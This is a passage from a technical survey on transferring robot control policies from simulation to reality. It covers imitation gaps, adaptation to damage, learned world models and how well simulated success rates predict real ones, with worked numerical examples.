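Inferring the conditions worked almost as well as being given them. Estimating the physical facts directly worked worse than ignoring them, which fits the earlier example of the block, where a single push was not enough to tell mass from friction. Estimating the 8 numbers avoids some of this problem, because two situations that need the same action can have the same 8 numbers. The comparison in the last row is a little unfair, because that method adapts slowly and was tested in conditions that kept changing.

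The real A1 carried loads of up to 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate, although it had trained with no more than 6 kg. With the module switched off and more than 8 kg on its back, it rarely fell but did not move forward. Outdoors, it crossed sand and mud without a failure and got down steps on a hiking trail in 70 percent of trials, having never met stairs in training. Kumar and colleagues ran only five trials of each indoor task, and stopped after two when a method failed badly, to protect the robot. Still, they got these results without fitting anything in the simulator to the real A1, whereas the Minitaur and ANYmal had both needed better motor models.

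### What the teacher never demonstrates

A student can copy its teacher faithfully and still do the wrong thing. Suppose 80 percent of the gripper's cartons are full. The teacher is given each carton's weight, so it squeezes a full carton with 10 N and an empty one with 1 N. Before touching a carton, the student cannot tell whether it is full. The squeeze that minimizes its average squared error is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 N, which crushes every empty carton. A light test squeeze would show whether the carton is full, but the teacher already has the weight, so it never makes one for the student to copy.

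Researchers call this mismatch the *imitation gap*. In *Learn to Teach*, Wu, Nal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a staircase, where a teacher with a map of the ground steps down confidently but a student without one cannot tell that it has reached the edge.

Their method trains both policies together in the same simulated episodes. At first the teacher chooses all the actions. The student's share then rises steadily to 20 percent, and the teacher learns from the results of both policies' actions. In Georgia Tech (2026), the university's account of the work, Wu compares this to a graduate student who teaches undergraduates while still learning. Giving the student a much larger share made training unstable. Mixing brought the student's actions closer to the teacher's, but it would probably not solve the gripper's problem, since the teacher would still be given the weight and would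 not need to test for it.

In 4,096 simulated environments, the student succeeded 96 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for a student trained in the usual two stages. Wu and colleagues do not claim a better final policy, but their method needed half as many simulated samples and saved about 12 hours of graphics processor time.

They then ran the student on Digit, a two-legged humanoid, over more than 12 kinds of real terrain, including gravel, rain-soaked grass and a sandy volleyball court. Training had not included soft ground or sand. Digit also walked across a whiteboard scattered with poppy seeds, where the manufacturer's controller failed. Wu told Georgia Tech that the policy had looked "not terrible, but not great" in simulation, and that the team had doubted it could handle rough ground in the real world. The paper doesn't include the number of real trials or falls, so readers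 can't estimate from it how likely Digit was to cross a new surface on its first attempt.

Copying may suit walking better than lifting because the student learns about the ground from every step, so it needs no special test. The approach remains common. For example, *T-GMP* (2026) trains a separate privileged policy for each type of terrain to produce walking data for a humanoid, and each policy takes about 12 hours to train.

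A control loop running below the policy can also make some corrections. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an announcement by the humanoid maker Figure, describes one that measures and corrects the turning force in the joints at least a thousand times a second. Such a loop can compensate for errors in the simulated motors so that the policy doesn't have to. Figure says ten of its robots walked with the same network and no individual tuning, but it gives no failure rates.

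### Pushing a box of unknown weight

In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how much an estimate of hidden properties helps a robot arm push a box to within 3 cm of a target. Their *context-aware* policies receive the current positions and a few numbers, the *context*, that a second network infers from recent movements. They trained this second network in three ways: to reproduce the simulator's true values, such as the box's mass and friction; to help predict the next state; or to help the policy score well.

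The real tests used three table surfaces and four boxes with different fillings. Each policy made five attempts with every combination, 60 in all, and the results table averages three training runs of each method. In the harder version of the task, the boxes were also unevenly weighted.

| Policy | Even load, simulation | Even load, real | Uneven load, simulation | Uneven load, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
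| No context (domain randomization) | 93% | 69% | 68% | 32% |
| Context trained on true values | 97% | 71% | 67% | 33% |
| Context trained on next-state prediction | 99% | 78% | 78% | 48% |
| Context trained on the policy's score | 97% | 78% | 59% | 31% |

The results are more mixed than the abstract, which reports that context-aware policies beat the baseline in every setting. With uneven loads, two of the three methods did no better than the policy without context, partly because one of the three score-trained runs never learned the task even in simulation. Next-state prediction helped with both even and uneven loads, but it narrowed the gap between simulated and real performance only slightly, from 24 to 21 points with even loads and from 36 to 30 with uneven ones. Most of its benefit came from a policy that did better both in simulation and on the real arm, and the simulator still overestimated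 the policy's real performance.

### A damaged robot and a map of gaits

This kind of adaptation is limited to what the policy learned. If a leg breaks off, the best gait may be one the policy has never used. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014; published in *Nature* in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues had a robot search for a new gait by trying several, using a simulator to narrow the search.

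The robot had six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers described each gait. Before the robot was damaged, a program simulated millions of gaits and sorted them by the share of time each leg spent on the ground. With five possible shares for each of six legs, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The program kept the fastest gait it found for each combination, which gave a map of about 13,000 gaits and their predicted speeds.

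When the real robot slows down, it tries a promising gait from the map for a few seconds and measures its speed. The program then corrects the prediction for that gait and, to a lesser degree, for similar ones. Suppose the robot has lost its middle left leg, and a gait predicted to reach 0.30 m/s reaches only 0.05. The program also lowers its predictions for other gaits that rely on that leg, so the next trial uses a quite different one. The search stops when a measured speed exceeds 90 percent of the best prediction left on the map. If a gait reaches 0.22 m/s and the best remaining prediction is 0.24, the robot keeps that gait, since 90 percent of 0.24 is 0.216.

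In separate tests, the team shortened a leg, cut the power to one, removed one, and removed two. The median recovery took 8 trials and 66 seconds, and most runs needed 3 to 16 trials. The new gaits reached 0.17 to 0.24 m/s, depending on the damage, while a standard hand-designed gait reached 0.03 to 0.05 m/s. Without the map, a standard search over all 36 numbers found no working gait. A robot arm tested with 14 kinds of joint damage learned to drop a ball into a bin in fewer than 10 trials.

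Simulating an undamaged robot cut the damaged robot's search for a gait from an impractical number of real trials to about eight. Even the undamaged robot needed a median of 3 trials to settle on a gait, because the gait that was fastest in simulation was not always fast in reality.

Whether those trials count as separate attempts depends on what happens when one goes badly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes *reset-free* methods, which choose each new action from wherever the last one left the robot, so the robot can do the whole search on the way to its destination. Eight trials can be part of one successful trip if a bad one only makes the robot limp for a few seconds, but on a ledge the first trial may end the attempt with a fall.

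### When adaptation can save a first attempt

Adaptation can rescue a first attempt only if the machine's sensors detect the difference between simulation and reality early enough for a correction to work, and before the machine takes a step it cannot undo. The correction must also be within the range the policy practised. The gripper with two kinds of carton meets these conditions because its sensors detect slip at once, the full carton is still on the table, and the policy practised squeezing harder.

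Kumar and colleagues tested a harder case, something like a step onto ice, by pouring oil over a plastic sheet and wrapping the A1's feet in plastic. In one run that they analysed, the robot started to slip after about two seconds and the module's estimate changed. The robot then roughly recovered its normal rhythm, with slightly more force in the knee, while the estimate still indicated a slippery surface. The A1 crossed in 90 percent of runs. Its training had included friction coefficients down to 0.05, so the recovery was within what it had trained for.

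Ice is much more dangerous at higher speeds and on slopes. Training rewarded the A1 for speeds up to 0.35 m/s, at which it moves 3.5 cm between updates of its estimate. At the 1.5 m/s that ANYmal reached, it would move 15 cm. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.05, a robot standing on a slope steeper than about 3 degrees slides whatever its legs do. It can avoid this only by staying off the ice, but a robot without a camera can't detect the ice until it steps on it. Sudden drops on stairs also sometimes made the A1 fall, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that a truly reliable walking robot needs vision.

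Early decisions are a weak point even when the sensors reveal the difference. Besides the box, Iannotta and colleagues tested their policies on a simulated pendulum, and varied how many recent movements the estimate used, from 10 to 30. Policies using shorter histories usually did slightly better. The researchers think this is because a policy waiting for a long history has to make its first, possibly critical, decisions from a faulty estimate.

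A policy cannot measure a brittle object's breaking force during a lift, because fingertip readings can be the same for a strong wine glass and a weak one until one of them cracks. Often it does not need to. A glass that weighs 3 N, with a friction coefficient of 0.4, needs a squeeze of 3.75 N, and a policy that starts gently and tightens only when the glass slips will stop a little above that. But if a squeeze of 3 N is enough to break it, the same policy will tighten until the glass breaks. The hand would have to support the glass from below, and a policy that has practised only squeezing cannot produce that grasp during the lift.

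A robot may have nothing to adapt to during an attempt if the effect of a mistake is delayed. Suppose it stacks its cartons correctly, but damp has weakened the bottom one, which collapses an hour later. RMA's estimate covers half a second, and its training episodes last at most 1,000 decisions, or ten seconds, so a policy trained this way gets no penalty for anything that happens later. A longer memory would not help if the damp carton felt the same as a dry one during stacking. Before stacking, the engineer could have the robot press on the bottom carton with more force than the weight of the stack, so that a weak carton would fail early and only that carton would be lost.

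## Simulators learned from data

The simulators described so far use equations that people wrote, even when engineers fitted the numbers or used a network for the motor forces. A *world model* is a simulator that a program learns from recordings of what happened after past actions. It can learn how a carton wall dents from recordings of real cartons denting, without anyone writing an equation for it. But no set of recordings covers every action, and a policy that practises in a world model tends to drift towards actions the recordings lack.

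### How a program learns to simulate

Each recording consists of many steps in which the robot was in state s, took action a, and ended up in state s′. A network learns to make the recorded next states as probable as possible:

$$\hat{\psi}=\arg\max_{\psi}\sum_i \log p_{\psi}(s'_i \mid s_i,a_i)$$

Here ψ stands for the adjustable numbers in the network. To simulate a run, the program picks a starting state, gets an action from the policy, and feeds both to the network, which predicts the next state. The program then repeats the cycle from that predicted state. Usually the model also learns to predict the reward, so reinforcement learning can improve the policy on these runs as it would in an ordinary simulator.

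If the sensors measure the state directly, as joint sensors do, the network can predict their readings. A camera image contains far too many numbers for this to work well, so many world models compress each image into a short code and predict the next code. Large video models instead predict the next frames themselves. This takes much more computation, but an engineer can start with a model already trained on a huge collection of video and set up a new scene with a single photograph.

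### Why policies find the gaps in the data

Suppose people collect data by operating the gripper by remote control, always squeezing with 13 to 14 N. Every carton rises with the fingers, so a network trained on these recordings may well predict a rising carton for any squeeze. If it does, a policy trained in this model learns to squeeze with 0 N, because the reward subtracts 0.02 points per newton. The policy scores 1.00 in the model, but the real carton stays on the table.

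Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, explain that many models fit a small data set equally well but disagree outside it. If a program picks one of them, its long-term predictions often leave the range of the data and become essentially arbitrary, but the model still assigns them full confidence. Training then favours policies that these predictions happen to make look good, much as picking the best of 1,000 policies favours lucky errors.

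PILCO, a method from 2011, keeps all the models that plausibly fit the data. It uses a *Gaussian process*, which predicts the next state as a bell curve that widens away from the data. PILCO starts with random commands on the real machine, fits the Gaussian process to the recordings, and calculates how the uncertainty spreads over the following steps. It then adjusts the policy to do better on average across all the plausible models, runs it on the machine, and adds the new recordings to the data. PILCO needed 17.5 seconds of experience on a real cart to learn to swing up a pole and balance it.

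Averaging in this way would correct the gripper's mistake. Suppose the model treats every slipping point between 0 and 13 N as equally likely. A squeeze of F newtons then holds the carton with probability F/13 and scores F/13 − 0.02F on average. That is 0.37 at 6.5 N and 0.74 at 13 N, so the policy learns to squeeze with 13 N, which holds the real carton.

Neural networks handle large amounts of data better than Gaussian processes, but a single network doesn't measure the uncertainty in its predictions. A common substitute is to train an *ensemble* of several networks on different random samples of the same data. Their predictions tend to be similar where there is plenty of data and to differ elsewhere, so a policy that relies on one network's mistake will often fail in the others. But all the networks can make the same mistake if the data leaves out some outcomes. For example, if the machine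 held on to every carton in the data, they may all predict that a carton always rises, and the ensemble will be as wrong as a single network.

### Short imagined runs

Errors also build up over a long imagined run. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) therefore starts each imagined run from a state the machine has visited and stops it after k steps. The program can still generate a huge number of imagined steps, but none is more than k steps from a state the machine has visited.

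They prove a lower limit on the policy's real score. It is the score in these short runs minus a correction, which simplifies to

$$C(k)=2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k}\varepsilon_{\pi}}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, ε_π measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error per step under the new policy. Longer runs shrink the first term, because they show more of what the new policy does, but they enlarge the second. Comparing k steps with k + 1 shows that another step is worth adding as long as γᵏε_π is greater than ε_m. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.10 and ε_m = 0.09, the best length is 11 steps. If ε_m is larger than ε_π, the best length is zero, and the program should not use the model.

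The best length for a simulated run depends on how well the model predicts for a policy it has no data from. If we assume the worst, the model's error grows by twice the change in the policy, and the best length is always zero. Janner and colleagues measured the growth and found that the error rose as the policy moved away from the data, but more slowly when the model had learned from more data.

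In one set of tests, a simulated four-legged robot trained with a learned model reached in 300,000 steps the performance that a strong method without such a model needed 3 million steps to reach. For a simulated hopping robot, single-step runs in the learned model already gave much of the benefit, and the best schedule lengthened the runs from 1 step to 15 during training. Runs of 200 steps were still accurate but trained a worse policy, and runs of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. With short runs, the policy usually scored lower in the model than in the environment, so it wasn't exploiting the model's errors. However, all these tests used a physics simulator in place of the real world, so the model never had to learn the behavior of real friction or sensors.

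*Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that once the model is good enough, training often uses 5 to 20 times as many imagined steps as real ones, but that the real steps remain essential as a check on the model's errors.

### Penalties, and recordings of failure

Another remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward where the model is unsure:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here u is a measure of uncertainty, such as the disagreement within an ensemble, and the engineer chooses λ. Suppose λ is 1, and u is 0.5 for a squeeze of 5 N and zero for 13 N. The model predicts a score of 0.90 for the 5 N squeeze, but the penalty reduces it to 0.40, below the 0.74 for 13 N. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) describes a related method that estimates where the model is reliable and adapts the imagined runs to that estimate. Both methods keep the policy near actions in the recorded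 data, which is safer but may rule out a better action that nobody has recorded.

The engineer can also record the missing actions. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) trains its video model on about 50 successes and 50 failures per task, with an emphasis on near-successes. Policies often make these mistakes, which look so much like successes that the model has to learn the small differences in movement that decide the outcome. For the gripper, recordings of a few dozen dropped cartons would correct the model's false prediction that no squeeze is needed.

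### When better predictions give worse control

A world model learns to predict well on average, but the engineer wants a policy that does the task well. Researchers call this difference *objective mismatch*.

Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 lifts, 900 with strong squeezes and 100 with squeezes close to the slipping point. Model A is right about all the strong squeezes but only half of the others, so it is 95 percent accurate. Model B is right about all 100 lifts near the slipping point but wrongly predicts a drop for 90 of the strongest squeezes, so it is 91 percent accurate. The best policy uses the smallest squeeze that holds, and finding that squeeze requires accurate predictions near the slipping point, so Model B gives the better policy despite its lower overall accuracy.

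Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how poorly a learned model can control a machine while still predicting well. They started with a model of a simulated cart and pole that scored 176 when used to plan commands. A search program then adjusted only the network's last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, to lower the score without making the predictions worse. The score fell to 98, while predictions on the test data improved slightly. The commands planned with the two models were nearly the same except around one moment, when a small change in the model led to a very different outcome.

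The search was designed to find a bad model, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. The team also trained 1,000 models of the cart and pole in the usual way. Better predictions on data from near-perfect runs tended to go with higher scores, but they found no clear trend on data spread over all the possible states.

As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to errors close to the best path. This helped when data was scarce, but it requires knowing the best path in advance. Models trained only on data very close to that path did worse, because the machine strayed into situations the model had not learned. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) says the mismatch is often acceptable for a single fixed task but matters more when the environment changes.

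### Learning on the robot

Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, trained four robots without physics simulators or demonstrations. While each robot practised in the real world, a second program trained a world model on the robot's recordings and a policy on 16-step runs generated by that model. The world model compressed sensor readings into codes and predicted the next code. The team kept policy training from changing the world model, because such changes would make its predictions too optimistic.

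| Robot and task | Real practice | Result | Methods without a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged A1: get off its back and walk | 1 hour | Rolled over, stood up and walked | Rolled over but never stood |
| UR5 arm: move balls between bins | 8 hours | 2.5 objects a minute, close to a person with a joystick | Dropped balls back in the same bin |
| XArm arm: move a soft object between bins | 10 hours | 3.1 objects a minute, comparable to a person | Dropped the object back in the same bin |
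| Small wheeled robot: drive to a goal by camera | 2 hours | Reached the goal and stayed near it | About as good |

Kumar and colleagues had taught the same type of four-legged robot to walk with no real-world practice, but only after more than a day of training in a physics simulator. *DayDreamer* took an hour of practice on the real robot, which fell repeatedly. Falling is acceptable for a 12 kg robot on a floor, but the method is unsuitable on its own for an action that has to work the first time. *DayDreamer*'s walking result also comes from a single training run.

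The XArm had trained after dark. When sunrise cast sharp shadows across the scene, its performance collapsed, and it needed about five more hours of practice to recover.

### Practising inside a video model

By 2026, researchers were training robot policies inside large video models. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) began with a policy that had learned from demonstrations on a small robot arm. Each task started with one image and an instruction, and the video model generated eight runs of up to 40 steps from the policy's actions. GPT-4o, an AI model that can interpret images, classified each run as a success or a failure. Reinforcement learning then made the actions from successful runs more likely. Training took one to two days on four graphics processors.

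The team compared this with practice in SIMPLER, a physics simulator built to match the same robot, and tested the policies on the real arm in five sets of ten trials per task.

| Real task | Demonstrations only | Plus practice in SIMPLER | Plus practice in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put an eggplant in a sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
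| Put an eggplant in a basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The 18-fold improvement claimed in the abstract comes from the sink task, where the starting policy almost always failed. The comparison with SIMPLER is more informative. The policy trained in the video model did better on three of the four tasks, even though SIMPLER had copies of the test scenes and practice in the video model did not include those tasks. But the two policies were also trained with different rewards. The starting policy succeeded so rarely in SIMPLER that the team had to give partial credit for each step, so the difference in results may not be due entirely to the simulator.

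Sharma and colleagues then let the policy practise in the video model, starting from the first image of each test scene, without any real attempts. Success at closing the drawer rose from 62 to 100 percent, but performance on other tasks generally fell.

Other papers report similar results. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), feedback from a world model raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4 to 75.1 percent, compared with 61.4 percent for π0.5, a widely used robot policy. *WorldSample* (2026) mixed generated experience with practice on the real robot and averaged 82 percent success over five tasks, while two other methods that use world models, WMPO and VLAW, reached 69 and 64 percent. On the hardest task, WorldSample succeeded only 42 percent of the time. *X-World* (2026) instead builds the policy on what a video model has learned. It succeeded in 98 of 120 real trials, compared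 with 70 for the best of its three rivals. Research groups also use video models to rank finished policies, according to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026).

A policy trained this way can exploit the judge's errors as well as the model's. In *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the best of 13 AI judges of robot tasks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on one benchmark. This figure averages the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing would score 0.5. If a judge is right 77 percent of the time on both, and a policy succeeds in 10 of 100 runs, the judge would pass about 8 of the successes and 21 of the failures, so nearly three-quarters of the rewarded runs would be failures. Training can still work, because a success is more likely to earn a reward than a failure, but it can also teach the policy to produce failures that look like successes.

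### Where generated physics breaks

Video models and physics engines (simulators that calculate motion from equations) tend to fail in different places.

| | Physics engine | Video model |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Someone has to build each object and scene, and images often look artificial | Learned from real footage; a photograph is enough to start |
| Soft materials | Often replaced by rigid bodies to save computation | Learned, if the recordings contain them |
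| Rare events | Available on demand, if the equations cover them | Unreliable unless the recordings contain similar ones |
| Conservation | Objects keep their identity and mass; energy can drift with coarse time steps | Nothing guarantees it |
| Unseen actions | The same equations apply | Depends on how well the network generalizes |

The XArm learned to move a soft object that hung from its gripper on a string, and it sometimes used the string to pull the object out of a corner. To simulate this, a physics engine would have needed a model of the object, the string and the corner. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually leave out debris and uneven ground or replace them with simple random noise, while a learned model can learn the real pattern of these disturbances from its recordings.

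Simulators learned from data have no built-in rule that matter persists. In one run predicted by the model in *DayDreamer*, an orange ball turned green. Video models can also blur the robot's arm or make it disappear. Sharma and colleagues warn that a policy may exploit such errors, and recommend rigorous safety checks before anyone uses these policies where mistakes are dangerous.

Like SimFoundry, a video model that starts from a photograph has to estimate each object's weight, and its estimate depends on what was typical in its training data.

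### Predicting an action nobody has taken

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well video models predict the results of unfamiliar actions. The researchers trained six models on expert demonstrations and gave them 1,750 sequences of commands. These included expert movements, altered expert movements, expert movements applied to a different scene, actions chosen by a trained policy, and valid movements drawn from the robot's full range. A physics simulator carried out the same commands to supply the correct result, and the researchers compared the path of the robot's hands in the generated video with the path in the simulator.

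All six models did worse on the unfamiliar actions. The error in the hands' path, a measure that also counts wrong rotations, grew by 10 to 35 mm. The share of visibly broken videos rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Broken videos are easy to discard, but some that looked fine showed the robot doing something different from the command. Chen and colleagues also cite MiraBench, a benchmark on which video models sometimes did not respond to changes that should have caused failure, or were biased towards good outcomes.

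Training on a wider range of actions cut the main error score by 19 to 48 percent, depending on the model. Adding about 1,011 hours of other robot recordings to the training data for the team's own model, WorldSync, lowered its score only from 23.4 to 22.8 mm. These results suggest that the variety of actions matters more than the number of hours. But WorldSync had already learned from general video and a wide range of actions, so broad data may still be useful.

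Chen and colleagues then had policies practise in either WorldSync or Ctrl-World, another video model, which they trained only on expert demonstrations. They tested the policies on four real tasks, such as stacking cups and packing a box, with 25 trials each. The policies succeeded in 59 of the 100 trials before practice, 61 after practice in Ctrl-World and 78 after practice in WorldSync. The difference between the two models is probably not due to chance, but they also differ in design, so the wider range of actions in WorldSync's training data may not explain all of it.

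The case for trusting a learned simulator about a new action is that few actions are entirely new. A robot that has never put this eggplant in this sink has probably reached for, grasped and lowered other things. *World-Gymnast* improved its policy on tasks left out of the practice set, and Janner and colleagues found that their models handled unfamiliar policies better as the training data grew. If the new action combines familiar movements and the robot can correct itself along the way, rehearsal in a good world model seems likely to help.

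The case against learned simulators is strongest when an action causes an effect that is missing from the recordings. *WorldSample* reports that a video model trained on general footage did poorly on the target robot until the team adapted it with data from that robot. Even very broad data may leave out the quantity that decides the outcome. A video model trained on thousands of clips of breaking wine glasses can probably generate a convincing picture of a glass shattering in a robot's hand, but the clips don't show how many newtons broke each glass. For the earlier glass, which breaks before the grip is tight enough to lift it, the model could easily show a successful lift. Fixing that would take recordings of similar glasses that include the force.

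## Does success in simulation predict success in reality?

A laboratory can score ten policies in simulation within an hour, but testing them on a robot may take a week. The simulated scores can replace those tests only if they predict which policy is best or how often a policy will succeed on the real machine. A simulator can rank policies correctly even when its estimates of their real success rates are far off.

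### Three measures of agreement

Suppose four policies succeed in 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of simulated runs, and in 30, 35, 40 and 45 percent of real ones. An engineer who picks the policy with the highest simulated score also gets the best real policy. But if she expects it to succeed in 90 percent of real runs, her estimate will be twice the actual rate.

The most common measure of agreement is the correlation coefficient:

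$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Here x_i is the success rate of policy i in simulation, y_i is its success rate in reality, and the bars mark averages over the policies. The coefficient r is 1 when the pairs lie on a rising straight line, near 0 when they show no linear trend, and −1 when they lie on a falling line. The slope of a rising line doesn't affect r, so r is 1 for the four policies even though every simulated rate is double the real one. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) named this the sim-to-real correlation coefficient in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. The Spearman correlation is a variant that applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their rates.

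*Rank violation* measures how much an engineer could lose by trusting the simulated order:

$$V=\frac1N\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;|y_i-y_j|\cdot\mathbb{1}\big[(x_i<x_j)\neq(y_i<y_j)\big]$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when simulation and reality disagree about which of two policies is better, and 0 otherwise. For each of the N policies, the formula takes the largest real difference among its disagreements, then averages these differences. Ranking two policies in the wrong order therefore raises the result much more if they are 40 points apart in reality than if they are 1 point apart.

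Neither measure shows whether the simulated rates are right. An engineer can check this by averaging the performance gap, |x_i − y_i|, over the policies. The table compares the simulator from the example (A) with another (B) on the same four policies.

| | Simulated success rates | Correlation r | Rank violation | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 60, 70, 80, 90% | 1.0 | 0 | 37.5 points |
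| Simulator B | 35, 30, 45, 40% | 0.6 | 5 points | 5 points |

Simulator A is better for choosing a policy. With Simulator B, the engineer would choose a policy that succeeds 40 percent of the time instead of 45, but she would know roughly what to expect from it. Papers usually report r and rank violation, so readers often have to work out the average gap from the tables.

### The robots that slid along walls

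Kadian and colleagues wanted to know whether the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a competition held entirely in simulation, had ranked its entrants correctly. Entrants wrote programs that steered a simulated robot through scanned buildings to a given point. The researchers filled a room of 6.5 by 10 metres with tall cardboard boxes in three arrangements, scanned each in about ten minutes, and loaded the scans into Habitat, the simulator the competition had used.

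They then trained nine networks, which differed in their sensors and training settings, on other buildings. Each network drove a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, three times along each of five routes in each arrangement. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of the goal. The networks also drove these routes in the scanned copies. The 405 real runs took more than 40 hours, and the 405 simulated runs took less than a minute.

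With the competition's settings, all but one of the networks succeeded in nearly every simulated run. Their real success rates varied widely, and the correlation (r) between simulated and real success was only 0.18. For a second score, which also rewards short routes, r was 0.60. By that score, 9 of the 36 pairs of networks ranked in a different order in simulation than in reality.

One cause was that a simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping, as in many simulators and video games, where sliding makes movement smoother for human players. The networks had learned to drive into obstacles and slide around them, but on the real LoCoBot, a bump sensor stopped the robot on contact. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from start to end, even if that line cut through a wall, so some routes were measured as shorter than the shortest possible route.

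Kadian and colleagues then searched for better settings by trying sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. They kept the combination with the highest correlation, which had no sliding and no random error.

| | Competition settings | Retuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, success rate | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Correlation, route score | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Pairs in the wrong order, route score | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
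| Average gap, route score (out of 1) | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The network that did best on the real robot also ranked first in simulation under the competition settings, but only by 0.81 to 0.80 over two others. On the real robot, it scored 0.74 and the other two scored 0.58 and 0.61. With the retuned settings, its lead in simulation grew to 0.06.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers used the same 405 real runs to choose the settings and to measure the result. Picking the best of 22 combinations favours those that did well by chance, and the researchers did not repeat the test in another room. Switching off sliding would very likely help elsewhere too, since the real robot cannot slide. Removing the random error is harder to justify, because real wheels do slip. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of the error, based on measurements of the same type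 of robot, did not match the conditions in their room.

### Robot arms in copied scenes

Most newer tests involve robot arms and policies that learned from real demonstrations, so the simulator is used only for testing. SIMPLER, which Sharma and colleagues compared with their video model, was an early simulator of this kind. Its developers saw differences in camera images and motor control as the main obstacles, tried to match both to the real robot, and reported that simulated results tracked real ones.

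Ranawaka and colleagues compared simulated and real runs in this way, using scenes that SimFoundry builds from video. Five policies attempted four fairly simple tasks, such as putting a cup in a bowl. Three policies, each further trained on 50 real demonstrations per task, attempted three longer tasks, such as opening a drawer, putting a marker in it and closing it. Each policy attempted each task 25 times in reality and 25 times in simulation, for a total of 725 real and 725 simulated runs. The abstract reports an average r of 0.911 and an average rank violation of 0.018, or about 2 percentage points. The last column below is calculated from the published success rates.

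| Task | Policies | Average real success | Average simulated success | r | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker in cup | 5 | 67% | 65% | 0.995 | 2 points |
| Serve fruits | 5 | 25% | 30% | 0.960 | 8 points |
| Clear table | 5 | 13% | 21% | 0.810 | 10 points |
| Cup in bowl | 5 | 90% | 74% | 0.907 | 15 points |
| Throw away trash | 3 | 23% | 1% | 0.910 | 21 points |
| Store marker | 3 | 47% | 8% | 0.915 | 39 points |
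| Stack dishware | 3 | 80% | 33% | 0.883 | 47 points |

The correlation between simulated and real success rates is about the same for the simple and the long tasks, but the average gap between the two rates is 9 points for the simple tasks and 36 for the long ones. One policy stacked the dishes in all 25 real runs but in 34 percent of simulated ones.

The high correlations on the long tasks are also based on little data. In the trash task, the three policies succeeded in 0, 4 and 0 percent of simulated runs, so the correlation of 0.91 depends on one successful run out of 75. If that run had failed, all the simulated scores would have been zero and the correlation would have been undefined. With only three policies, r would exceed 0.9 about one time in seven even if simulated and real scores were unrelated draws from a normal distribution.

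Ranawaka and colleagues got closer agreement on the long tasks by starting some simulated runs partway through, for example with the drawer already open. The average gap fell from 36 to 17 points, and the average r rose from 0.90 to 0.95. This method helps show which step a policy struggles with, but it is less convincing as a forecast because it compares part of the task in simulation with the whole task in reality. Making the simulated task easier can offset the excess difficulty of a simulator that is too hard.

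*WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of r = 0.91 between simulated and real success, for scenes that its system builds from a panoramic photograph. The study tested four policies on three tasks, under four conditions ranging from familiar scenes and objects to unfamiliar ones, with 100 simulated runs and 20 real ones for each combination. The correlation covers 16 points, one for each policy and condition, averaged over the tasks.

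A single correlation across policies and conditions can hide errors in how a simulator ranks the policies. Suppose policy P succeeds in 80 percent of real runs in a familiar scene and 40 percent in an unfamiliar one, while policy Q succeeds in 70 and 30 percent. In simulation, the two policies' rates are swapped. The simulator then ranks the policies wrongly in both scenes, but r over the four points is 0.88 because success rates fall in the unfamiliar scene both in simulation and in reality. Lu and colleagues say that their simulator preserved the order of the policies, and their points lie close to the line where simulated and real success rates are equal, so their evidence is stronger than the correlation alone.

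### Weaker results, and what separates them

The teams that built these simulators reported the highest correlations, and other researchers have found lower ones. Ranawaka and colleagues ran their policies in PolaRiS, another system that copies real scenes, and found an average correlation of only 0.31 over the six tasks where r could be calculated. But PolaRiS gets its better results after policies have had a little extra training in its simulated scenes, a step they left out. Their comparison is fair for an engineer who wants to test a policy as it is, but it does not measure PolaRiS at its best.

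*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with the same real robot arm. Five policies that follow written instructions attempted nine tabletop tasks in 1,115 real runs and 11,800 simulated ones. The experimenters changed one thing at a time: the lighting or sharpness of the images, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction, or the object the arm had to handle.

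| Simulator | Average r | Average rank violation |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 13 points |
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 6 points |
| REALM | 0.79 | 3 points |

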